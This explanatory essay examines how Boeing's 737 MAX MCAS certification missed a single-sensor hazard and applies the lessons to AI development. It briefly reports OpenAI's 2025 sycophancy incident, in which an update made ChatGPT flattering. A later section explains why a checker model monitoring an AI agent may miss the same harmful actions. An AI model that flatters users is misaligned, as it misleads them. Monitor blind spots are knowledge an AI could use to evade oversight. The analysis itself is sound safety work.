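Under DO-178C, developers break the system's requirements down into more detailed ones, write code for each, and keep records that link every requirement to its code and tests. Suppose MCAS is required to command nose-down trim when the AOA value passes a threshold. A tester enters a value above the threshold, the software issues the right command, and the test passes. The software would issue the same command if the value came from a broken vane on an aircraft in level flight.

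The software's assurance level determines how much evidence developers need. Levels range from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would have no effect on safety. Tests at Level C must run every statement in the code. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which led to Level C. According to Hampton and Daniels, this level did not require the more detailed analysis of component failures that might have drawn attention to the AOA sensor. The amount of analysis required therefore depended on the same hazard rating that the analysis might have shown to be wrong.

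ARP4754A is where the MCAS problem should have come to light, because it asks developers to validate requirements, meaning to check that they are the right ones. The FAA agreed to Boeing's process for doing this, and Boeing's plan stated that the process met the standard's objectives. JATR found numerous instances where it did not:

- Boeing applied the standard only to the changed areas of the aircraft.
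- It could not trace every requirement to its source or its tests.
- It recorded assumptions in separate documents instead of its requirements database. An engineer looking at a requirement would not see the assumption behind it, and there was no obvious step for checking whether the assumption still held.
- Some notes in the database read like requirements, but Boeing had not marked them as requirements to verify.
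- Its hazard assessments appeared to describe a finished design instead of helping to shape it.

JATR also recommended testing cases in which pilots do not respond as the designers expect, for example when they fail to trim the aircraft back after a fault. Tests based on the requirements are unlikely to include such cases if the requirements assume that pilots will respond correctly.

Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, argues that the standards were also at fault. Boeing had documented the assumption that pilots would recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and follow the checklist. This relied on an undocumented assumption that a false MCAS activation would always look continuous. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, pausing each time the pilots trimmed back.

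ARP4754A includes checks for mistakes of this kind, such as whether a requirement contains errors of fact. But engineers who believe a false assumption will answer that it contains none. Rose says the standard lacks a step-by-step way to challenge what engineers think is true.

Rose also reproduces parts of two fault trees, diagrams that trace a dangerous event back to its possible causes. One shows a false reading from the left vane as a cause of misleading airspeed and altitude. The other shows an erroneous MCAS command as a cause of runaway trim. On the accident flights, a false reading from the same vane caused both events, a connection an engineer could easily miss when looking at the trees separately.

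### Applying STPA to MCAS

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed to find problems like this. Its main developer, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. The analyst defines the losses and hazards to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the system, identifies commands that could be unsafe, and works out how each could occur.

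One hazard with MCAS is a stabilizer so far nose-down that the pilots cannot hold the nose up. MCAS is a controller that runs on a flight control computer and commands the stabilizer to move. The pilots are also controllers, with their own switches, column and hand wheels.

The analyst next describes the controller's process model, which is the set of assumptions about the aircraft built into its logic. The two main assumptions in MCAS are that a high AOA value means the aircraft is approaching a stall, and that the aircraft is back in trim if a pilot has just used the trim switches. Both were false on the accident flights.

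The feedback to MCAS consisted of the angle of attack (AOA) from one vane, the Mach number, the flap position, the autopilot status and the pilots' use of the trim switches. Pulling back on the control column, the most natural sign that a pilot disagreed, had no effect on MCAS.

STPA gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to nose-down trim from MCAS, they produce the following:

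| How the command is unsafe | Example for MCAS |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed. | The AOA really is high in manual flight, but MCAS does not trim. The column feels too light, and the pilot may pull into a stall. |
| It causes a hazard when given. | The AOA is normal, but MCAS trims nose-down. |
| Its timing or order is wrong. | MCAS trims again five seconds after a short pilot input, before the aircraft is back in trim. |
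| It stops too soon or lasts too long. | MCAS keeps trimming past the point where the pilots can hold the nose up with the column. |

For each example, the analyst asks why the controller would issue that command in that situation. MCAS could trim nose-down at a normal angle of attack because the vane was bent, broken or miscalibrated. It could trim again too early because its logic treated any pilot input, however short, as a full correction. The second cause needs no additional fault, since the software would be following its specification.

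Finally, the analyst turns the unsafe commands into requirements. MCAS must not act on one vane's reading when it conflicts with the other's. It must not repeat its command during a single high-AOA event, or move the stabilizer farther than the pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing's redesigned software includes versions of all three requirements, according to Hampton and Daniels.

### Would STPA have found the fault in advance?

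That table is easy to fill in after two crashes. In a 2024 MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, Rose applied STPA to the same systems and found that it helped to check assumptions about pilots, find unstated ones and judge whether intended behavior was safe. But Rose already knew which assumptions had been wrong. Appicharla, who favors a systems approach, quotes the psychologist James Reason's warning that hindsight tempts observers to wonder how the people involved could have been so blind.

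The best evidence comes from a project in which the analysts did not know what problems had been found in service. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how specialists from the FAA, NASA, the UN's aviation agency and the European and Brazilian regulators learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed standard safety assessments. The organizers compared the results with the in-service problems only after the analysis was done.

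One system could automatically shut down an engine that was stuck at high thrust, and the analysts found ways it could shut down both engines. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) reports that the flaws exactly matched the causes of two incidents, in 2016 and 2018, that the analysts had not known about. In 2018, the aircraft landed but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff could not find the problem because no component had failed.

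The project also asked the specialists whether STPA would catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice. Of those surveyed, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer, which would fit a group of 16 with 11 in favor and one against. All of them thought STPA was a stronger way to identify assumptions about software and people, but they were noticeably less certain that it would catch the MAX problems more reliably.

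There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Thomas wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, and the vote on the MAX was an opinion about an accident whose causes everyone already knew. Leveson also helped conduct an earlier comparison on an Army helicopter's warning system, in which STPA found every hazard cause that a separate traditional analysis had found, and more. Trials by people with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

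JATR's findings support a different explanation, that Boeing needed to apply the existing standard properly more than it needed a new method. JATR concluded that ARP4754A already contained guidance on safety assessment that Boeing should have used for MCAS. The June 2016 emails also show that Boeing's engineers thought of both a false AOA reading and repeated activations. They misjudged how serious these were.

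STPA would very likely have recorded the dangerous cases, because an analyst has to consider what happens when a controller gives its command at the wrong time. This is more systematic than relying on an engineer to raise the question in an email. But Boeing would have had to repeat the analysis after the 2016 redesign, because the same cases would have looked much less alarming for the original, weaker version. Someone with the authority to change the design would also have had to take the results seriously.

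### Compliance and safety

Boeing and the FAA maintained after the crashes that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations. Teal, the chief project engineer, went further, telling House Committee staff that by defining, delivering and certifying the aircraft, Boeing had determined that it was safe.

The committee argued that if an aircraft that met the rules could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. JATR's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote to the FAA that as systems become more complex and interact in unexpected ways, rules are less likely to cover every situation, so compliance "does not necessarily ensure safety".

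It is also unclear whether the aircraft fully complied. JATR found the documents on MCAS so fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had demonstrated full compliance. It asked the FAA to review compliance with three regulations, which cover flight guidance systems, the flight manual and stall demonstrations. KNKT reported that MCAS's reliance on one sensor had met all certification requirements, but only on the basis of incorrect assumptions about the crew and an incomplete review of what they would face in the cockpit.

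The dispute is partly about what "compliance" means. A regulator's approval records that someone presented evidence and someone else accepted it. If the evidence depends on a false assumption, the paperwork can be in order while the aircraft fails to meet the purpose of the rule, and sometimes even its wording. In the 2018 engine incident, the design violated a regulation, and the people who approved it overlooked the violation.

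The record supports both changing the rules and giving the FAA better ways to check what manufacturers tell it. The first is needed if the 737 MAX met the rules and still crashed, and the second if Boeing did not really meet them.

Teal's defense that Boeing followed its process is weak even by Boeing's own standards. The company's instructions for safe design told engineers to eliminate a hazard, or reduce it through design features or warnings, before relying on pilots. JATR found that Boeing had not done this for MCAS, and recommended that manufacturers aim first for a safe product and then show that it complies with the requirements.

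### Requirements for a learned model

MCAS was conventional software, so an engineer could compare each line of code with a requirement. Machine learning makes this much harder. Training on examples shapes a neural network's behavior by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a requirement. The network's specification is spread across a description of the task, the training data and the measure of success used in training.

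Aviation regulators are adapting their methods to machine learning. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) approach, called "learning assurance", developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, such as the range of altitudes, weather and lighting for a camera that recognizes runways. They must then show that the data covers those conditions, test the trained model on separate data, and check that it still works once installed on the aircraft's hardware. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them.

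SAE International and EUROCAE, the US and European standards bodies, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. Their initial work focuses on models that learn from labeled examples and do not change after training. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in use. The first kind is easier to certify because it stays the same after regulators assess it.

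These methods would not automatically have prevented the MCAS fault. Suppose Boeing had trained a neural network to do the same job using recordings from thousands of flights with working vanes. The network could learn to trim nose-down at high AOA and pass every test on similar flights. But the data would also contain the unwritten assumption that the vane is always right. Someone would have to notice this and add examples of false readings with the correct responses.

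Learning assurance is therefore closer to DO-178C than to a complete safety case. It gives evidence that the model does its assigned task under defined conditions. Engineers still have to decide at the aircraft level whether the task is safe and what should happen when the model or its sensors are wrong.

### Behavior documents for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI models face a harder version of this problem, because they cannot list every task that people will give a model. Some publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business using the model and an individual user give conflicting ones. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, rewritten in January 2026, has a few absolute prohibitions but relies mainly on explaining values and priorities so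 that the model can use judgment.

These documents resemble Boeing's higher-level requirements more than the detailed MCAS specification. An instruction to be honest, or to avoid serious harm, is like the rule against objectionable interactions with piloting. Both state the right goal but don't define what counts as meeting it. The detailed specification is in the training examples and the scores that reward some answers over others, which may not match the document.

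OpenAI had such a mismatch in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. The Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users. But as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the other results looked good, so OpenAI released the update. It withdrew the update within days.

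The three questions about MCAS apply here too. The training produced answers that scored well, but the scoring conflicted with the published document. As with the test pilot's report in 2016, someone noticed the conflict before release, but no formal requirement made the company stop and resolve it. The consequences were far less serious, and OpenAI could reverse the change much faster than Boeing could repair a fleet.

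A developer can reduce this risk by linking each important statement in a behavior document to tests, as aircraft engineers link requirements to tests. The tests should include unusual cases and cases where the model has false information. Testing can't provide the same assurance for a model as for a small program, since a model may behave differently when a request is reworded. The links would at least show which statements nobody had tested.

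A system can meet its requirements perfectly and still be unsafe, because the requirements themselves may be unsafe. Researchers have started using STPA to check for this. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that developers need a systematic method to be highly confident that they have found all the significant risks. It cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Finding these defects at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

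The method is useful for learned models because the analyst can start from a model's possible actions without understanding every number inside it. For example, suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. It could fail to copy some records, delete the originals when it should have kept them, delete them before checking the copies, or stop halfway through. Engineers can write a testable requirement for each possibility, such as blocking deletion until a separate program has confirmed that the copy is complete. An instruction to "be careful with customer data" would cover all four cases in principle, but engineers would not know from it what to test.

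## Rating the hazard and relying on one sensor

In airliner certification, engineers assign a function a hazard grade based on how much harm it could do if it went wrong, then use that grade to decide how many sensors it needs. Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades, which did not require a second sensor.

### Four grades and their numbers

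Engineers assign the grades in a functional hazard assessment, which they are supposed to carry out before they choose a design. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or acted at the wrong time. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be:

| Grade | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Safety margins fall slightly, or the crew has slightly more work. | 1 in 1,000 |
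| Major | Safety margins fall significantly, or the extra work makes the crew less efficient. | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Safety margins fall a long way, or the crew is under so much strain that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely. | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely. | 1 in a billion |

The descriptions come from ARP4761, an industry standard for safety assessments, and the four probabilities from AMC 25.1309, the European regulator's guidance. The FAA's guidance at the time, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1A from 1988, had no separate "hazardous" grade. It sets a limit of 1 in a billion for catastrophic failures but requires only that major ones be "improbable", which covers anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. This may explain why KNKT puts the limit for a major failure at 1 in 10 million when summarizing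 the circular but at 1 in 100,000 when analyzing MCAS.

In 2001, an advisory group recommended replacing the FAA's rule. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) complained that the FAA's delay in updating it let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance". The FAA adopted a new rule that treats hazardous failures separately in August 2024.

Suppose a fleet has 250 aircraft that each fly 2,000 hours a year, or 500,000 hours in total. A failure at the highest rate allowed for "major" would happen five times a year. At the highest rate allowed for "hazardous" it would happen once in 20 years, and for "catastrophic" once in 2,000 years.

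The grade also determines how thoroughly engineers have to look for causes. They don't have to calculate the probability of a minor failure. They normally have to do two further analyses for hazardous and catastrophic failures, and usually do neither for major ones. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take each component in turn and ask what happens if it fails. In a fault tree analysis, they start from the dangerous event, work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and calculate how likely those combinations are.

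### Why Boeing chose "major"

Boeing first assessed MCAS in late 2012, in a flight simulator with a moving cockpit. Boeing tested two unintended activations, one that moved the stabilizer 0.6 degrees, the most MCAS could move it at the time, and one that lasted three seconds. Pilots tried to recover from these failures in level flight and in a windup turn. Boeing rated both failures "major".

In 2016, after raising the limit to 2.5 degrees, Boeing reviewed the hazard ratings and kept them. According to Boeing's documents, pilots tried the full movement at low speed in the simulator and rated it only minor. Engineers then reasoned that high speed was still the worst case and that little had changed there. KNKT reports this account, but also states in its analysis that Boeing never simulated the 2.5-degree movement. The two accounts conflict, so it is unclear whether Boeing skipped the test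 or ran it and got a falsely reassuring result.

In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false AOA reading. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop, but they had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings, so a reassuring result would not be surprising. Boeing concluded that a crew could hold the nose up with the column alone, and that trimming or using the cutout switches would help but was not essential. This conclusion relied on assumptions about how quickly and correctly pilots would respond.

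Boeing rated the same failure higher, as "hazardous", in the operational flight envelope. A flight envelope is a range of speeds, altitudes and loads on the aircraft. The normal envelope covers routine airline flying, while the operational envelope extends further, roughly to the point where warnings such as the stick shaker begin. A windup turn takes the aircraft into this outer region, where it is already near its limits and the pilot has less room to recover from an unwanted push on the nose.

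### What a higher grade would have changed

Because unintended activation was rated only "major" in normal flight, Boeing did not draw a fault tree specifically for it. KNKT argues that the two further analyses would have shown that a single failure could set off MCAS. It also says that meeting the limit for a hazardous failure, 1 in 10 million, generally requires measurements from two sensors.

The available figures on AOA sensors only partly support that second point. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, Boeing reported 25 false stick shaker activations during or shortly after takeoff, most of them due to AOA failures. That is about one per 10 million flight hours, though the true rate was probably higher because the count leaves out false readings at other times. Still, one vane was roughly a hundred times more reliable than a "major" rating required, and close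 to the limit for "hazardous".

KNKT also estimated the sensor failure rate from the Lion Air crash. The 737 MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by then, with two sensors on each aircraft, and one sensor had failed. This gives a rate of 1 in a million hours of sensor operation, ten times the limit for a hazardous failure. But an estimate based on one failure is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000.

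A "hazardous" grade in normal flight would therefore have forced Boeing to examine the sensor and defend a very thin margin, which a determined engineer might have managed. A "catastrophic" grade would have ruled out relying on a single vane, no matter how reliable it was. The 1988 circular requires engineers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and that failure must not prevent the aircraft from landing safely.

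JATR recommended that the FAA re-examine every "major" hazard that relies mainly on the crew for protection, to see whether it could be catastrophic. This check is useful for anyone reviewing a hazard assessment, because a rating that assumes people will respond correctly can understate how severe the failure would be if they didn't.

### The 1 in 1,000 credit

Boeing still had to show that MCAS met the limit of 1 in 10 million for the "hazardous" case. It did this partly by factoring in how rarely an airliner is in the operational envelope. The FAA's flight test guide, Advisory Circular 25-7C, puts that probability at 1 in 1,000. JATR found that Boeing's safety assessment had combined this figure with the probability that the system would fail.

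The calculation multiplies two probabilities:

chance of the hazardous event = chance that MCAS activates falsely × chance that the aircraft is in the operational envelope

If the product of the two probabilities must be no more than 1 in 10 million and the second is 1 in 1,000, the probability of a false activation can be as high as 1 in 10,000. For the fleet of 250 aircraft, that would allow 50 false activations a year instead of one every 20 years.

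With the credit, the "hazardous" grade allowed MCAS to fail more often than the lower "major" grade, which had a limit of 1 in 100,000. In practice, the "hazardous" grade no longer added to the reliability that MCAS needed.

JATR objected to Boeing using the 1 in 1,000 figure to calculate whether a system was reliable enough. In its view, the flight test guide gives the figure to help test pilots choose which conditions to fly when they evaluate an aircraft's handling, and Boeing's use of it was not standard practice in the industry. JATR added that a hazard grade should account for anything that makes a failure worse, such as the crew's workload, several warnings at once, or a connection between the failure and the part of the flight envelope the aircraft is in.

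That last point is the most serious, because multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the events they describe are independent. Such a credit can be reasonable for a broken windshield wiper, which matters only in rain and doesn't make rain more likely. But a false MCAS activation can push an aircraft out of the normal envelope, as it did on both accident flights. Once MCAS has activated, the chance of being outside that envelope is much higher than 1 in 1,000.

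The 2016 redesign further weakened the case for the credit. It removed the g-force condition, so false activations were no longer mostly limited to the unusual maneuvers described in the credit.

### One false reading, several failures

Boeing made the same mistake about independence when it analyzed the sensors. Both accident flights had what engineers call a common-cause failure, because one false AOA reading caused the misleading instruments and warnings as well as the MCAS activations.

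Suppose that misleading instruments and false nose-down trim each have a probability of 1 in 10 million per hour. If they had separate causes, the chance of both in the same hour would be 1 in 100 trillion, which is too small to plan for, but if a single vane causes both, the chance is still 1 in 10 million. The chance of two failures equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given the first*. On the accident flights, the chance of false trim given misleading instruments was close to one as soon as the flaps were up.

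The AOA scenario that Boeing's failure analysis covered was the loss of one signal while the other was false. Boeing treated the two faults as independent and multiplied their probabilities, which put the combined probability below even the maximum allowed for a catastrophic failure. This approach was defensible for the airspeed and altitude displays, since pilots who lose one reading can usually compare the others. But it did not account for the risk from MCAS, which a single faulty vane could trigger.

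On earlier 737s, a false AOA reading was a noisy nuisance, and that experience could have made a single bad vane look harmless. Boeing had records of 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker activated during or shortly after takeoff, a slightly different count from the 25 above. Eighteen flights turned back, three diverted and five continued to their destinations, including the Lion Air flight the night before the crash. The outcome of the other flight is unknown.

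Boeing expected pilots to notice MCAS partly because the trim wheels beside them would spin visibly and loudly. KNKT suggests that the stick shaker, which the same faulty vane set off, could have drowned out the sound of the wheels. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment for the stabilizer did not include the stick shaker or the other alerts. The assessment therefore did not account for the possibility that one faulty vane could both trigger MCAS and make it harder for pilots to notice.

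### Comparing the two vanes

The 737 MAX had a second angle-of-attack (AOA) vane that could have exposed the error. In a December 2015 email quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether "some checking" took place. Boeing nevertheless certified MCAS with one sensor.

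MCAS could have switched itself off when the two vanes disagreed, as it does in Boeing's later redesign. Identifying the faulty vane would have required a third sensor, so that a computer could ignore the one that disagreed with the others, but switching off did not require identifying it. Boeing had graded the loss of MCAS as minor, with a limit of 1 in 1,000, and its unintended activation as major or worse, so switching off would have replaced a worse failure with a milder one.

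JATR was not sure that losing MCAS was minor. Boeing had added the function to meet handling requirements, and neither Boeing nor the FAA had applied the FAA guidance on how reliable such functions should be. This doubt makes relying on a single sensor harder to defend, because a function that needs high reliability should not depend on one vane.

The aircraft did have software for comparing the vanes, but only to display the "AOA disagree" alert, which the supplier's mistake had left inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. The House Committee traced what Boeing did after missing the problem in a July 2015 test:

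- In August 2017, three months after the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing sent the supplier a report describing the fault.
- In September 2017, Boeing decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, along with the launch of a larger model, the MAX 10. An employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed.
- Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it.
- In August 2018, Boeing produced a manual for Lion Air that described the alert as if it worked.

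Boeing said after the crashes that the alert was not necessary for safe flight. It would not have stopped MCAS, and it would have added one more message to an already confusing cockpit. It would probably have helped the maintenance engineers in Jakarta most. An alert that airlines wrongly believe they have is worse for safety planning than one they know is missing, because nobody will arrange another way to find the fault.

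Another proposed system, synthetic airspeed, might have caught the false reading in the air. The system, which Boeing uses on the 787, estimates an aircraft's speed from several other sources of data and compares the estimate with the measured speed. It can also detect an implausible AOA reading and stop other systems from using it. Curtis Ewbank, the Boeing engineer who later wrote to the Senate about the 737 MAX's certificate, had worked on the aircraft's cockpit systems. In a 2019 internal complaint, which *The Seattle Times* reported that October, he said managers had rejected synthetic airspeed for the 737 MAX because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training.

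Ewbank acknowledged that nobody could be certain synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes. That would have depended on whether Boeing connected it to MCAS or only to the pilots' displays. Comparing the two angle-of-attack vanes would have been cheaper and more direct. But the complaint is evidence that an independent check on the sensor data was technically possible, and that Boeing considered factors other than safety when deciding whether to add one.

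### Was MCAS a stall protection system?

The rules might also have excluded reliance on a single sensor in another way. Some aircraft have a system that pushes the nose down as a stall approaches, either to prevent the stall or to make it unmistakable to the pilot. Because such a system is dangerous if it activates at the wrong time, the FAA's flight test guide says that no single failure should be able to set it off.

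Boeing has said that MCAS was meant to improve handling and was not an anti-stall system. JATR could not rule out that it was one. The answer depended on how the 737 MAX would behave near a stall without help from software. If the nose dropped clearly by itself, MCAS was only improving the feel of the controls. Otherwise, MCAS might have been providing the nose-down movement that the rules require.

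The evidence for the second possibility came mainly from Boeing's flight tests. Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft's stall characteristics were unacceptable with the older speed trim system alone. JATR examined data from tests flown with the flaps and landing gear up, and the nose appeared to drop because of the automatic systems, probably because MCAS moved the stabilizer.

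Boeing's test pilots had also stopped pulling the column back when another system began to make it harder to pull. The rule requires a nose-down movement that the pilot cannot easily stop. Because the pilots had stopped pulling, the test may not have shown whether they could have stopped this movement.

However, JATR saw nothing unsafe in a limited simulator session of windup turns (tight turns, here at high speed) without MCAS. During the review, Boeing also flew such turns with the whole speed trim system off, at up to about twice the normal load, and found no unsafe behavior. But these tests did not address the doubt, which was about stalls at low speed.

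JATR asked the FAA to review the classification question and to check how Boeing had dealt with single failures, but it did not conclude that Boeing had broken the rule. The question should have been answered before certification, because the answer could have determined the number of sensors without any argument about probabilities. Certifiers should consider what a function does to the aircraft as well as what its designers call it.

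### Can AI developers state a failure rate?

A developer who followed the aviation method would estimate how often an AI model could cause severe harm and compare the estimate with a limit. No developer can currently do this convincingly for a general-purpose model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that companies should ideally define how much risk is acceptable. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on directly, and recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds.

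AI companies' safety policies generally work that way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, grades dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical" and links those grades to safeguards. Like the first half of a functional hazard assessment, the grades rate how bad the consequences could be. The framework lacks the second half, a numerical limit on how often the safeguards may fail.

One obstacle is the amount of testing required. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the developer would have to repeat them after any change that affected the model's behavior.

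Even a very low failure rate matters when a system has many users. A service that answers a billion requests a day and fails on 1 in 10 million would still fail 100 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. The researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a test set, then used the most dangerous requests to predict how dangerous the worst request in a much larger set would be. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

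This is real progress, but it assumes that future requests will be like the ones in the test. Unlike a vane, a model can fail more often because people want it to. They deliberately search for requests that defeat its safeguards, and once someone finds one, others can copy it. A failure that was one in a billion last week may then become common.

The probabilities in an aviation safety assessment apply mainly to hardware, which wears out or breaks at rates that engineers can measure. Aviation standards do not assign a failure rate to software, and rely instead on assurance levels such as those in DO-178C. An AI developer who cannot give a failure rate for a model is therefore in a similar position to Boeing's programmers, but the model is much harder to specify and test than Boeing's software.

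### When one model checks another

Developers often use a second AI model to check the first, for example by reading an agent's planned actions and blocking dangerous ones. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and the checker misses 1 harmful action in 100. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a harmful action gets through in 1 of every million tasks. As with Boeing's credit, the result is right only if the two failures are independent.

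In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. Each program was run on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

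AI models share even more, including much of their training data and many of their training methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time.

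Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A more capable checker will therefore catch more mistakes overall, but the ones it misses may increasingly be ones the first model also misses.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend using a different measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so a favorable review from a similar model is weaker evidence than it looks.

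Most of this research uses test questions with known answers rather than agents taking dangerous actions, and some shared errors may come from badly written questions. It does not give developers a number they could use in a safety calculation, but it is strong enough to rule out assuming, without evidence, that errors are independent.

A developer can test for this problem by collecting cases in which the agent went wrong and counting how many the checker catches, instead of measuring how often the checker is right in general. If the checker misses 30% of these cases, the combined rate in the example is about 1 in 33,000, not 1 in a million.

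Even if the checker and the agent are very different models, both may approve the same harmful action if they read the same false web page or corrupted customer record. Two flight control computers would likewise have made the same mistake if both had relied on the same faulty vane. It is better to give the checker information from another source. For the most serious actions, the final check can be ordinary software that does not interpret anything, such as a program that enforces a bank's fixed daily limit on an agent's transfers.

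## Assuming that pilots will respond in time

Boeing graded a false MCAS activation as "major" because it expected pilots to notice the stabilizer moving within seconds and correct it. The failure would then mean extra work for the crew, but it could destroy the aircraft if they did not respond. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House Transportation Committee's staff he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene.

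The hazard grade therefore depended on a prediction of how pilots would respond. To check it, a certifier needs to know how quickly ordinary airline pilots respond when a failure surprises them, and what happens if they respond slowly. Boeing relied on standard FAA figures for the response time, and had already seen one alarming result from a slow response in its own simulator.

### Four assumptions about the crew

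Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment of MCAS used assumptions based on FAA guidance, and that it uses them for flight controls on all its models. Four of them concerned the pilots:

1. Pilots readily recognize an unwanted command and can counter it by moving the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering the failure does not take exceptional skill or strength.
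3. The pilot acts immediately to reduce heavy control forces, by trimming again or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorized for the failure.

The assumptions about overriding the failure and about skill and strength follow two sections of Part 25. One, section 25.672, covers automatic systems that improve stability. If such a system fails, pilots must initially be able to counter the failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way. This is a design requirement, so the manufacturer should have to show that the design meets it, but Boeing listed it among its assumptions.

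The assumption about trimming comes almost word for word from a passage in the FAA's flight test guide that defines "short-term" control forces, such as the force a pilot has to hold just after a failure. The guide treats these forces as brief on the assumption that the pilot will immediately trim them away. This is a sensible way to decide how heavy a control may be for a few seconds, but it is not evidence that pilots trim immediately.

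The same assumption explains why Boeing was not worried about repeated activations. According to JATR, Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would retrim the aircraft after each.

### The pilot as part of the system

The FAA's guidance on safety assessments lets a manufacturer assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure. The NTSB pointed out that this is allowed partly on the condition that the manufacturer shows its controls and warnings minimize crew errors. Boeing had not examined every warning that could accompany a false activation, so it had not fully met that condition.

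The safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond in time to a false activation. Without that assumption, a false activation would have been classified as catastrophic, and the design would have needed a second angle-of-attack vane instead of relying on one.

Boeing defended this approach after the Lion Air crash. In November 2018 its officials met the Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots. According to a transcript quoted by the House Transportation Committee, one official denied that MCAS had a single point of failure, because the function and a trained pilot were both "part of the system". Committee staff asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, whether the reliance on one sensor and the missing risk assessment had raised serious red flags for him. He said they had not, because the design was based on pilots intervening.

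If the pilot is a component, the safety assessment needs a failure rate for the pilot as well. In December 2018 an FAA risk analysis assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false MCAS activation, a figure that the committee considered far too optimistic. Even this figure causes trouble for the "major" grade:

chance of a crash = chance of a false activation × chance that the crew fails to stop it

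A "major" failure may happen once in 100,000 flight hours. If 1 crew in 100 fails to stop it, there is a crash every 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic event. The vanes were more reliable than a "major" grade required. At one false reading per 10 million hours, the same calculation gives one crash per billion hours, exactly at the limit. If 1 crew in 50 fails instead of 1 in 100, the rate is twice the limit.

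### What four seconds allows

FAA guidance divides a pilot's response into recognition, which often counts as one second, and reaction, which counts as three. These figures come from instructions for flight tests. A test pilot knows the failure is coming, so the guidance tells the pilot to wait three seconds after recognizing it before starting to recover. JATR found that manufacturers seem to use this deliberate delay as a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds.

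At the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would move this far in four seconds:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

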